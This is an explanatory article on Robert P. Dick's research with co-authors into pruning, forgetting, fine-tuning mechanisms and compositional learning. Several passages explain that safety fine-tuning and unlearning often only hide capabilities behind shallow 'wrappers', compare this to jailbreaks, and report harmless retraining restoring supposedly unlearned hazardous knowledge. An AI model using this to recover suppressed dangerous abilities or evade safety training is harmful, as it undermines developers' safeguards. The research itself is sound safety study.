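# Robert P. Dick's research on fine-tuning and emergence in neural networks

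## Robert Dick's path to neural networks and the use of synthetic tasks

Robert P. Dick is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan. He built his career on embedded systems, the special-purpose computers inside cars, phones, medical devices and wearable sensors. Since about 2020 he has also co-written a series of studies of how artificial neural networks learn. In most of the later ones, the researchers train a small network on an artificial task whose rules they wrote themselves, then look at what changed inside it. From this work, Dick and his co-authors have argued that further training often hides a network's abilities without removing them, and that some abilities appear suddenly because they depend on the network having learned many smaller things first. His most frequent co-author on these studies is Ekdeep Singh Lubana, his former doctoral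 student at Michigan.

### From embedded systems to machine vision

Dick received his doctorate from Princeton in 2002 and taught at Northwestern University from 2003 to 2008, according to MICDE's *Robert Dick*, a profile from a computational research institute at Michigan. He also co-founded Stryd, a maker of wearable electronics for athletes, and was its chief executive. The research fields in the profile include power management, temperature-aware chip design, data compression and wireless sensor networks. Many of them involve making small devices useful despite limited battery power. The csauthors bibliography page *Robert P. Dick* lists at least 167 papers between 1997 and 2025, and neural networks rarely appear in the titles before 2018.

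Machine vision brought the two subjects together. In 2018 Dick published "Digital Foveation", named after the fovea, the small part of the retina responsible for sharp vision. A University of Michigan news item credits the technique to Dick and Lubana. It lets a camera deliver an image in reduced detail when the program analyzing it doesn't need more. In the version described in Lubana and Dick's (2021) patent application, *Digital Foveation for Machine Vision*, the system first checks whether an initial representation of the image is good enough for the task. Semiconductor Engineering's *Modeling computer vision on human vision* reported an 80% energy saving from changing the camera's firmware. A 2019 follow-up, *Machine Foveation*, used a neural network to estimate how much each pixel matters to the application.

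Even if the camera uses less energy, the neural network still needs energy to run. To shrink the network, an engineer has to know which parts are unnecessary, and that depends on how the network learned.

### How a network learns, and how it can learn the wrong thing

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each weight to increase the loss, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the loss is low and the network performs the task.

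Large networks are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a huge general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller one chosen for a particular purpose, often with a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower. Developers fine-tune models to make them good at a specific task and to stop them from producing harmful text.

A language model fine-tuned to tell whether a film review is favourable can learn to rely on a spurious cue, which goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. In a small set of reviews, for example, the word "not" may appear mostly in negative reviews, so the model can score well by detecting "not". Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, give the example of a review that begins "The movie was definitely not bad" and goes on to praise the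 twists and action. A model that relies on negation words will misjudge this review, and its accuracy on the original reviews would not reveal the problem.

A linear probe can test whether a network holds information that its accuracy score doesn't reveal. The researcher freezes the network, records its internal activity on many reviews, and trains a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum with a cut-off, to predict some fact from that activity. If the probe can distinguish favourable reviews from hostile ones but the network's own answers do not, the information is present and the output fails to reflect it. However, a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that every tool of this kind has pitfalls, so they combine several.

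### Pruning, normalisation and forgetting

In their first papers together on training, Dick and Lubana used ordinary photographs and standard networks. They tried to explain the success of techniques that engineers already relied on.

Pruning deletes weights, or whole groups of them, so that a network needs fewer computing resources to run. The usual scores for choosing which weights to delete had been designed for fully trained networks, but they also worked surprisingly well near the start of training. Lubana and Dick (2020) investigated why in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The paper opens with the use of networks in "intelligent edge systems", so embedded systems were still a consideration.

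Their method was to treat training as gradient flow, an idealisation in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move smoothly through time. Let θ stand for the weights, g for the gradient, and H for the matrix that describes how the gradient itself changes. One common score is the squared size of the weights, ‖θ‖². Another is |θᵀg|, an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weights were gone. A third, θᵀHg, comes from a method called GraSP, which deletes weights so as to enlarge the gradient and speed up later training. Under gradient flow,

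d‖θ‖²/dt = −2θᵀg

d²‖θ‖²/dt² = 2(‖g‖² + θᵀHg).

The first line contains the second score, and the second line contains GraSP's. The three scores therefore correspond to the size of the weights, the speed at which that size changes, and its acceleration. The loss-based score removes the weights that are changing least and so disturbs training least, which is a reason to use it early. This correspondence also reveals a fault in GraSP, because the weights whose removal enlarges the gradient tend to be those whose removal increases the loss most.

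The experiments support the warning about GraSP. Lubana and Dick removed 60% of the filters (groups of weights that each respond to one visual pattern) from the ResNet-56 network in 25 rounds, while training it to sort small photographs into ten classes. The unpruned network reached 93.1% accuracy. Pruning by size reduced accuracy to 91.95%. Basic GraSP reduced it to 10%, the level expected from guessing, and its inventors' proposed correction raised this to 86.23%. Taking the absolute value of the GraSP score, to preserve the gradient's size rather than increase it, gave 91.63%.

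The evidence for preferring size over the loss-based score is less striking. Pruning by size won in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but mostly by under one percentage point. The supporting theory is also loose. It shows that a network whose weights have moved far from their starting values must have a correspondingly low loss. This result applies to the network as a whole, so the claim about which weights to keep rests on the experiments.

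*Beyond BatchNorm* (Lubana, Dick and Tanaka, 2021), the first of several papers with Hidenori Tanaka of NTT Research, studied a different component, the normalisation layer. This layer rescales the activity inside a network to a standard average and spread, and deep networks often cannot train well without one. The original version, BatchNorm, calculates the average and spread from a batch of examples, which works poorly when batches are small. Researchers had proposed many replacements, each with its own failures. Lubana and colleagues compared ten normalisation layers and asked whether properties of the untrained network could predict how well each would work.

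Much of the answer depends on group size, the number of channels that a layer normalises together. Small groups keep the network's responses to different inputs distinct. For a layer of a given width, the number of independent directions in those responses is at least on the order of √(width / group size). More distinct responses were correlated with faster training, so closely that one could often pick the fastest layer before training. But small groups also enlarge the gradient as it passes back towards the input. The layer divides by a spread that is below one at the start of training. For BatchNorm the spread is about 0.83, so each layer enlarges the gradient by roughly a fifth, and twenty layers enlarge it by a factor of about 46. The smallest groups enlarge it even more, and training can break down. In a 20-layer network, test accuracy peaked at a moderately large group size, where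 the two effects balanced.

The predictions concern a network's state at or near the start of training, and the authors tested them only on image classification. They left language models for later work, noting that these have different training difficulties.

The third study came closest to the questions that Dick and his co-authors would ask about fine-tuning. A network that learns a new task tends to lose an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A popular remedy adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to the earlier task. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, rewrote the training step for a single weight under this penalty:

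new θ = (1 − ηλα)θ + ηλα θ* − η × (gradient on the new task).

Here θ* is the weight's value at the end of the old task, α is its importance to that task, λ is the strength of the penalty and η is the learning rate. The first two terms are a weighted average of the weight's current and old values. If ηλα is 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap to the old value before the new task pushes the weight away again. Over many steps, this effectively lowers the learning rate of the important weights and leaves the others free to change.

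This form shows two weaknesses in the remedy. First, nothing keeps ηλα between 0 and 1. At a value of 3, the update overshoots instead of averaging, so the gap doubles and changes sign at each step. In one experiment, five such weights out of 1.2 million were enough to make training unstable. Second, the usual importance scores tend to be lower in the later layers, where earlier research had found most of the forgetting.

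Lubana and colleagues separated the averaging from the learning step and measured each weight's importance to the old tasks relative to the new one, which keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. Across more than 2,000 trained models, accuracy rose by 6.2% on average and forgetting fell by 4.5%. The gain depended heavily on the data. On a sequence of 17 flower-recognition tasks with few pictures each, accuracy with the best-known form of the penalty rose from 41.3% to 60.0% after one pass through the data, but on a larger, more even set of photographs it rose only from 62.5% to 63.8%.

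A crude baseline that gave every weight the same importance reached 59.5% on the flowers, so much of the benefit seems to come from no longer neglecting the later layers, and little from measuring importance more precisely. Methods that store old examples and train on them again did better, at about 69%. The authors note that storing examples can take too many resources in embedded systems or compromise privacy.

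### Why build an artificial task

All this work measured forgetting as a drop in accuracy on the old task. Accuracy can drop whether a network has lost an ability or still has it but no longer shows it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know what the ability consists of, and nobody has a full list of the features that lead to the right answer for photographs or web text.

With a synthetic task, researchers know what the training data contains because they write the program that generates it. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on large and small circles and triangles in red or blue. They left small blue triangles out of the training data, so they knew that a correct small blue triangle was a new combination rather than a copy. They compare the approach to neuroscience, where researchers work out a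 mechanism in mice or fruit flies before testing it on the human brain.

The other advantage of synthetic tasks is that researchers can control them. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned networks to count letters and set the share of training examples containing a spurious cue to 0, 50, 80 or 100%, holding the rest of the task fixed, which no one can do with the text of the web. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues point out in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) that when a commercial chatbot solves a problem requiring several skills, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it combined them or the answer was in its training data. When it fails, the prompt may be the cause. In their artificial task, special symbols specify exactly which operations the network must apply.

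*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, which *Robert P. Dick* lists for ICLR 2024, is from the same period. In-context learning differs from fine-tuning because the model picks up a pattern from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

The method's weak point is that findings from small networks trained on synthetic tasks may not hold for large language models. Ramesh and colleagues cite a "universality hypothesis", the idea that networks of different sizes tend to learn similar functions from the same data. That would help with the difference in size but not the difference in data, since a language model's training text is far messier than strings generated by a short program.

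Okawa and colleagues warn that their observations are not definitive conclusions that carry over directly to large generative models, and Jain and colleagues say they aim to produce concrete hypotheses that others can test. Both teams also tried their ideas on somewhat more natural material. Jain's team used simple children's stories and Okawa's used photographs of faces, but these experiments were still small compared with a commercial model.

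Dick was mostly an adviser on the later papers. The contribution statement in Ramesh and colleagues lists him and Tanaka as advisers, and credits Lubana and Rahul Ramesh with the initial direction and problem set-up. For the fine-tuning study, Jain and colleagues name David Krueger, then at Cambridge, as the primary senior adviser, with input from Dick and three others. Lubana conceived that project and developed its hypotheses about the limits of fine-tuning. The papers present their conclusions jointly and do not attribute a separate view to Dick.

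## What fine-tuning changes inside a network

Image classifiers can rely on spurious cues, as the film-review model did. One might recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on rather than by their shape. The obvious fix is to fine-tune it on photographs whose backgrounds don't help identify the animal. Lubana, Dick and three colleagues asked whether such fine-tuning changes the network's mechanism, meaning the features it uses and the computation it performs on them.

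### Comparing the mechanisms of two networks

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines two networks as mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes to their inputs. A network is invariant to a change in one property of an image, such as the background, if its loss does not rise when only that property changes. The result depends on which changes the researcher tests, so two networks that differ only in how they respond to untested changes will count as similar.

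The paper also proposes a geometric sign of dissimilarity. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained networks. Mixing them in varying proportions gives a straight path between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its two values. Each mixture is itself a network with a measurable loss. The pair has linear mode connectivity if the loss along the path never rises above the matching weighted average of the losses at the two ends. A rise above that average is a loss barrier. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks may compute the same thing with their neurons in different orders, and averaging their weights would then produce nonsense. The paper therefore also tests paths after rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's.

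Dick and his coauthors conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two solutions, even after their neurons are rearranged, the solutions must use different mechanisms. The conjecture specifies a straight path because some low-loss path always exists between networks with enough spare neurons, and they easily found curved ones between networks with different mechanisms.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" presents its theorem as a proof of the conjecture for a simplified network with one hidden layer. However, the theorem proves the converse: if two such networks rely on features of different complexity, no straight low-loss path joins them. A barrier could therefore still separate two networks with the same mechanism. The paper addresses that possibility with measurements on small networks and a shorter argument about which neurons switch on together. For deeper networks, the only evidence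 for the conjecture is experimental.

### Planted boxes and a remedy

In the main experiments, the researchers added a spurious cue to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The cue was a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position indicated the class. The box is easier to learn than the object, so networks come to rely on it. The researchers could then remove the box, move it to a random place, or keep it where it was and swap the photograph behind it.

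Dick and his colleagues trained networks on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without. At small and medium learning rates, there was no loss barrier on the straight path between the old and new weights, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box whenever one appeared. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that did not rely on the box, but it also damaged the useful features from pretraining, leaving little advantage over training from scratch. The exception was when every pretraining image had a reliable box. Even fine-tuning at a small learning rate then changed the network's mechanism, because the network had learned nothing about the objects that it could reuse.

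The proposed remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, pushes the network away from its old solution by adding two terms to the usual classification loss on clean images. The barrier term drives the loss on images with boxes towards 1 at a random point on the straight path between the current and original weights. The invariance term reduces the difference between the network's average internal responses to images of each class with and without boxes.

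The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, when 60% of the pretraining images had a cue and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning used the medium learning rate. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and its boxes indicate the class by colour as well as position.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, remedy | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
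| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| Box randomised | 23.6 | 73.4 | 12.8 | 36.4 |
| Box kept, photograph randomised | 83.4 | 8.75 | 85.3 | 14.6 |

In the last row, the network with ordinary fine-tuning gives the answer that the box indicates 83.4% of the time, although the photograph shows something else. The remedy reduces this to about chance. A developer who tested only on clean images would see just the first row, so they would miss this problem and slightly prefer ordinary fine-tuning.

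The remedy is weaker on CIFAR-100. Randomising the box still lowers accuracy by six points, and 14.6% is far above the 1% expected from guessing. That figure rose to 46.0% when 90% of the pretraining images had cues. The comparison also somewhat favours the remedy, because it uses the original images with boxes while ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean ones. Without the barrier term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the box randomised was still 69.3%, so the invariance term seems to account for most of the effect there. On CIFAR-100, however, removing the barrier term cut that accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%.

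### Wrappers

In the box experiments, the old mechanism survived and still affected the network's answers. Jain and colleagues studied the harder case, in which fine-tuning does change the answers, and looked for the old capability inside the network. By their definition, a model has a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right result over a stated range of inputs. The range matters because a capability can be limited to certain inputs, as with an 8-bit adder, which can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

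A pretrained capability is strongly relevant to a new task if some adjustment of it gives right answers across the whole task, and weakly relevant if the adjustment works only on the fine-tuning examples. Suppose a model has learned to count the a's in a string, and a developer fine-tunes it to count b's using strings that all happen to have exactly one more b than a's. Given seven a's and eight b's, the model can get eight by counting the b's or by counting the a's and adding one. Given seven a's and three b's, the shortcut still gives eight instead of three, so counting a's is only weakly relevant to counting b's. Dick and his coauthors call the "add one" step a wrapper, a small local change on top of an otherwise intact capability.

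The researchers built some models with Tracr, a software library that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, so they know exactly how these models count. They also trained a transformer with about 3 million weights on strings from an artificial grammar. In pretraining, they varied the share of counting questions about b's from 0.1% to 30%. With enough of these questions, the model learned to count b's properly, even when most (but not all) of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. At 0.1%, it did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed.

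The authors then checked whether these models had really lost the ability to count a's:

- **Pruning.** They deleted the neurons whose removal should most reduce the loss on the old task. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's, while performance on b's fell.
- **Probing.** Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the model's internal activity, in most cases about as well as before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped when the capability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested.
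- **Reverse fine-tuning.** They trained the model on the old task again. Where the pretrained capability was strongly relevant, the model recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, and where it was weakly relevant, in about 3,000. A baseline model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and managed it only at the higher learning rate.

Training the model to give wrong answers whenever it should count a's made little difference. It relearned to count a's about as quickly, and probes could still read the count. In another variant, several symbols meant "count" in pretraining. After fine-tuning with one of them, the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that symbol. It still counted them perfectly with a different symbol if it had practised counting b's enough in pretraining. The paper compares this to jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to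 do what it normally refuses.

The wrapper result has exceptions, mostly in the paper's appendix. At the highest learning rate tried on the Tracr models, fine-tuning destroyed the counting ability, and reverse fine-tuning did not restore it. A second Tracr program, which sorts letters to find the fifth largest, was more fragile. Even the rate labelled "small" damaged its sorting step, and only the lowest rate preserved it. The wrapper result therefore depends on a low enough learning rate, and how low varies with the task.

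### Stories with a twist

For a more natural test, the team trained a model with 91 million weights on TinyStories, simple children's stories labeled for features such as a plot twist. They then fine-tuned it in three ways to stop writing twists. The harshest method paired requests for a twist with stories that had none. After this fine-tuning at the higher learning rate, only 12% of the model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Because their rates match, the two models are a good pair to compare when both train on stories with twists.

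| Training steps on twist stories | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control caught up by step 3,000, so on this measure the difference is speed. But its loss on twist stories never fell as low as the fine-tuned models' loss, so some gap remained that the share of twists doesn't capture. The percentages are also noisy. They come from a classifier with 92% accuracy, and one of the other fine-tuned models went from 88% at step 30 to 50% at step 300. The two milder methods had barely suppressed twists to begin with, leaving them in 31% to 69% of stories.

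### Does fast relearning mean that nothing was lost?

The tests differ in how much they prove. The paper defines a capability by what a linear readout can recover, so a successful probe comes close to satisfying the definition by itself, even if the network no longer uses the information. Fast relearning shows that the fine-tuned weights are a better starting point than the baseline's, but the old mechanism might be intact or might be damaged and quick to repair. Pruning is the strongest evidence. The researchers used the right answers to the old task to choose which neurons to delete, but deleting a handful of neurons could hardly build a counting routine, so the routine was very probably there already. They did not prune the story models, so only the weaker tests support the claim that those models kept their capability.

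Later experiments help separate the possibilities. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to a language model with 1.5 billion weights. A matched version was trained on the same names and answers, but never on the link between them. Both versions were then trained on thousands of other facts. The first version relearned the invented facts faster than the matched version learned them, which familiarity with the words alone cannot explain. The saving was modest, at about 18% fewer updates, and the model had only partly forgotten the facts when relearning began.

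In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by training a small model on English and Korean, then fine-tuning it until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model trained only on English. When they trained both models on Korean text, the fine-tuned one learned much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to match the same outputs showed no such advantage. Weights can therefore retain traces of an ability that output tests miss, and relearning speed can reveal them.

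Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one model regained the forgotten material within five passes through the data after unlearning. But its accuracy on everything it was supposed to retain was 0%, so the quick recovery is poor evidence that the model had preserved the skill. A model trained with another unlearning method did not recover at all within the test's limits.

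*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that when probes showed supposedly forgotten knowledge to be more accessible inside a model, more of it came back after retraining. Among models unlearned by the same method, the correlation was 0.45 or 0.71, depending on the version of the measure. Neither version predicted which individual facts would return.

In these experiments, quick relearning supports the claim that something useful survived. Only the pruning results come close to establishing the stronger claim that the relearned ability was never removed.

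### Attempts at lasting removal

Work on larger language models is broadly consistent with the wrapper account. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) cites studies in which common forms of safety training hid dangerous knowledge with minimal changes to the weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning. The activity was nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones, roughly where Jain and colleagues had often found wrappers. Jain's team had also warned that developers might accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes several cases in which harmless training data brought back material that a model had supposedly unlearned.

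*Position* (2026), a paper on terminology, proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for methods whose result matches a model retrained without the unwanted data, and calling anything less suppression or editing. The experiment with Korean suggests that matching outputs is too weak a standard, since a model can meet it and still relearn quickly.

Two approaches to unlearning have lasted better. Lee and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The new network learned the wanted behaviour but relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the model it imitated. They also tested a version that uses less computation by partly scrambling the old weights with noise instead of starting from random ones. At its strongest setting, this version was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the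 computation.

The other approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. There was no observed harm to unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models of biological sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins but no worse at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

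These results fit the TinyStories comparison, in which the model with no twists in its earlier training data took longest to learn to write one. They also suggest that the gap can be far wider for a large body of specialised knowledge than for a single feature of children's stories.

### Whether further training can add abilities

Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning on examples with known answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

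*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines two possible outcomes of training. Training expands a model's capabilities if the model can now solve some problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if both models can solve the problem but the trained one does so more often. Researchers can't run unlimited attempts, so they give both models a fixed number, and which outcome they find can depend on that number.

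In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model had become more consistent, but it could not solve a wider range of problems. *KARL* (2026), a study of models trained to search for information, found evidence that training can widen that range. Its trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, and it solved some problems that the original had failed every time. Sixteen attempts is few, however, and the original model might solve some of those problems with more.

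*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create new abilities, but not through reward alone. The paper attributes new abilities to reward combined with search, interaction or new information, which let the model reach solutions it would not otherwise have tried.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu cites a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other, although they had never seen the combination. In Qu's own tests on three small language models, a model that never produced a complete solution during training did not improve, even if it knew every step, because there was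 nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning brought large gains once such a model had been given a modest number of worked examples of the combination.

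## How models learn to combine skills

Composition is the ability to combine separately learned skills or concepts in cases not covered by the training data. Dick and his co-authors studied it in image generators and in transformers. Both could handle new combinations, but how well they did so depended heavily on which examples they were trained on. In Qu's experiments, a model could learn every step of a solution and still fail to put the steps together.

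### Eight kinds of shape

In a study presented at NeurIPS in 2023, Okawa and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. A trained model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Instead of a caption, each training picture had a three-digit code for shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). A large red circle is 000 and a small blue triangle is 111. The paper assigns a few codes inconsistently, but this digit order fits its results.

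The eight codes form the corners of a cube, which the paper calls a concept graph. An edge joins any two codes that differ in one digit, and the concept distance between two codes is the number of digits that differ. The researchers trained the model on 000, 100, 010 and 001, which represent large red circles and three variants that each change one property. The codes 110, 101 and 011 are at distance 1 from the nearest training class, and 111 is at distance 2.

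After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the model drew 50 pictures for every code, and three linear classifiers checked their shape, size and colour. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by epoch 4. Until epoch 10, the colours were strongly biased towards red, the colour of three of the four training classes. The model learned to draw the blue objects at distance 1 at about epoch 20, and at about epoch 40 it suddenly learned to draw small blue triangles. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned the nearer combinations first, out to distance 3.

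### Why the last combination arrives suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its shape, size and colour are all right, so the paper multiplies the three scores. Suppose the classifiers give 0.9 for shape, 0.9 for size and 0.5 for colour. The average is 0.77, but the product is only 0.41. If colour then improves to 0.9, the average rises by 0.13 and the product by 0.32. In the experiment, colour lagged behind the other two properties, and the product jumped when colour caught up.

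Dick and his co-authors call this multiplicative emergence. They suggest it partly explains the sudden gains seen in large models, although other researchers argue that such jumps can be an artefact of how the models are scored.

They also give a toy model of a task that needs n skills. At each training step, the network has probability p of acquiring each skill it still lacks. The chance that it lacks a particular skill after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has the skill is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The chance that it has all n is then

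P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Training steps | One skill | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 1% |
| 22 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 32 | 97% | 90% | 71% |
| 44 | 99% | 97% | 91% |

Performance on the ten-skill task starts to improve late but then rises quickly, passing 90% at step 44. That is only twice as many steps as a single skill takes, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the number of skills. The paper infers that a network that keeps acquiring basic skills would gain an "explosion of capabilities".

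The formula assumes that the skills are independent, that the network never forgets one, and that a network with all the skills can combine them. The results with circles and triangles cast doubt on the independence of the skills. If drawing things in blue were a single skill, a network that had it at epoch 20 should have been able to draw small blue triangles straight away. Instead, colour delayed that combination until about epoch 40. The toy model reproduces the shape of the learning curve, but it doesn't explain this delay.

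### Rare concepts and badly chosen examples

To find out how many examples a model needs to learn a concept, the researchers varied the number of pictures in one training class from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colour. It learned to change shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. In both cases, the model needed more examples to produce unseen combinations than to produce the training classes.

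Developers often filter harmful pictures out of an image generator's training data, but some always slip through. Okawa and colleagues suggest that the filter doesn't have to be perfect if a model can't learn a concept from fewer than a certain number of examples. However, ten pictures is a low threshold, and the two properties behaved differently even in this tiny world, so a developer would have to measure the threshold for the particular concept before relying on it.

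The researchers also designed a bad training set of 000, 100, 001 and 111. Every property still varies, but the only small object is a blue triangle. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Fine-tuning did not fix this, even at the full pretraining learning rate. The error remained after adding large blue triangles, and adding small circles of either colour overwrote what the model had learned about the other classes. A wrapper can adjust an existing capability, but here pretraining had never separated size from shape, so there may have been no suitable capability to adjust.

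Concept distance does not fully predict which training sets work. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers made mirrored versions of the good and bad training sets by swapping the two values of one property. One mirrored version of the bad set led to correct pictures for every code, while one mirrored version of the good set led to the same mistaken triangles.

The test on photographs used 15,000 faces from the CelebA dataset, labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. Again, the model mostly learned combinations at distance 1 before the one at distance 2. But it learned one distance-1 combination before the training classes, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the data. The model did not reach full accuracy on some combinations in the training time available.

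### Later tests with images

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to other kinds of image generator and to video. Models that predict continuous numbers, including diffusion models, did well on combinations at distance 2. MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing pieces from a fixed list, did poorly, but its performance improved sharply when the researchers replaced that choice with a continuous prediction.

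Incomplete labels also hurt the diffusion model, which typically failed on some unseen combinations when each property had a 10% chance of being absent from a training label. Web captions leave out far more than that, so the 2023 study, which used complete codes, tested the model under favourable conditions. Farid and colleagues also found that the same diffusion model improved gradually with one method of compressing the images and more abruptly with another, so the number of concepts in a task can't be the only thing that makes learning look sudden.

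In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations they covered. Covering more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, while adding images of the same combinations did not consistently help. With colour and shape, the models got every unseen combination right once training covered 75% of the possibilities.

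Shape and number of objects were much harder to combine. At the same 75% coverage, the models were perfect on the training combinations, but on unseen ones they got the shape right 10% of the time and the number 46% of the time. Most of these pictures contained touching objects, which the automatic scorer merged into one, so the true accuracy may be higher.

The study also tested whether skills are independent, using a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a size outside the training range, accuracy on the other three properties stayed at 100%. When they asked for a position outside the range, shape accuracy fell to 32% and size accuracy to 79.5%, although the requested shapes and sizes were familiar. The toy model's assumption of independence therefore holds only for some properties.

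### Applying functions in sequence

A transformer that solves a problem in several steps has to combine skills in a particular order. Ramesh and colleagues studied this in a paper first titled "How Capable Can a Transformer Become?", which appeared at ICML in 2024 under a later title. Each prompt listed five functions, followed by a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. In most experiments, each function replaced every symbol according to a fixed table. If the first function turns 3 into 7 and the second turns 7 into 1, a 3 should become 1 after both.

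Each of the five positions in the prompt had its own four functions, plus an identity function that changes nothing. Choosing one of the five options at every position gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, which the paper calls in-order compositions. If any of the 20 functions, or the identity, can appear at any position, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 sequences, nearly all out of order.

Some transformers learned to write out the string after applying each function. After training on 30 to 100 compositions, they were almost perfect on all 3,125. Others learned to give just the final string, and these failed on unseen compositions even after training on 2,000. In a simpler test with two substitutions, training on 500 of the 625 possible pairs was not enough for transformers to handle the other 125.

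The difference comes from what a network can do in one forward pass, in which information moves through its layers once to produce the next symbol. To apply F and then G in one pass, the network needs G in a later layer than F, and to apply G and then F, it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. A network that handles every order must therefore learn copies of the same functions at several depths, which requires varied training data. When the network writes out the steps, each intermediate string goes back in as input, so one copy of each function can serve at every step.

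Dick and his colleagues proved that a transformer capable of composing functions directly exists. Training did not produce one, probably because memorising the training compositions was an easier way to reduce the loss.

Direct answers did work for one kind of pair, in which one function substituted symbols and the other rearranged them. Training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the model to combine the rest correctly. The authors speculate that this is because the two functions act on separate features of the string, the identity of each symbol and its position.

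The researchers also looked inside the networks that wrote out their steps. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position. In a one-layer network, attention picked out the current string and the name of the next function. In larger networks, the accuracy of linear probes rose sharply after feed-forward layers but rarely after attention layers. This suggests that attention selects the function and the feed-forward layer carries it out.

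### When transformers failed to combine functions

A transformer trained only on single functions could not combine them, even with the intermediate steps written out. This contradicts the toy model's assumption that having all the skills is enough. Adding just ten in-order compositions to the training data let the transformer succeed on other in-order ones, but even 100 out-of-order examples gave only limited success on out-of-order compositions. No training set in that experiment led to full success across the roughly four million possible compositions.

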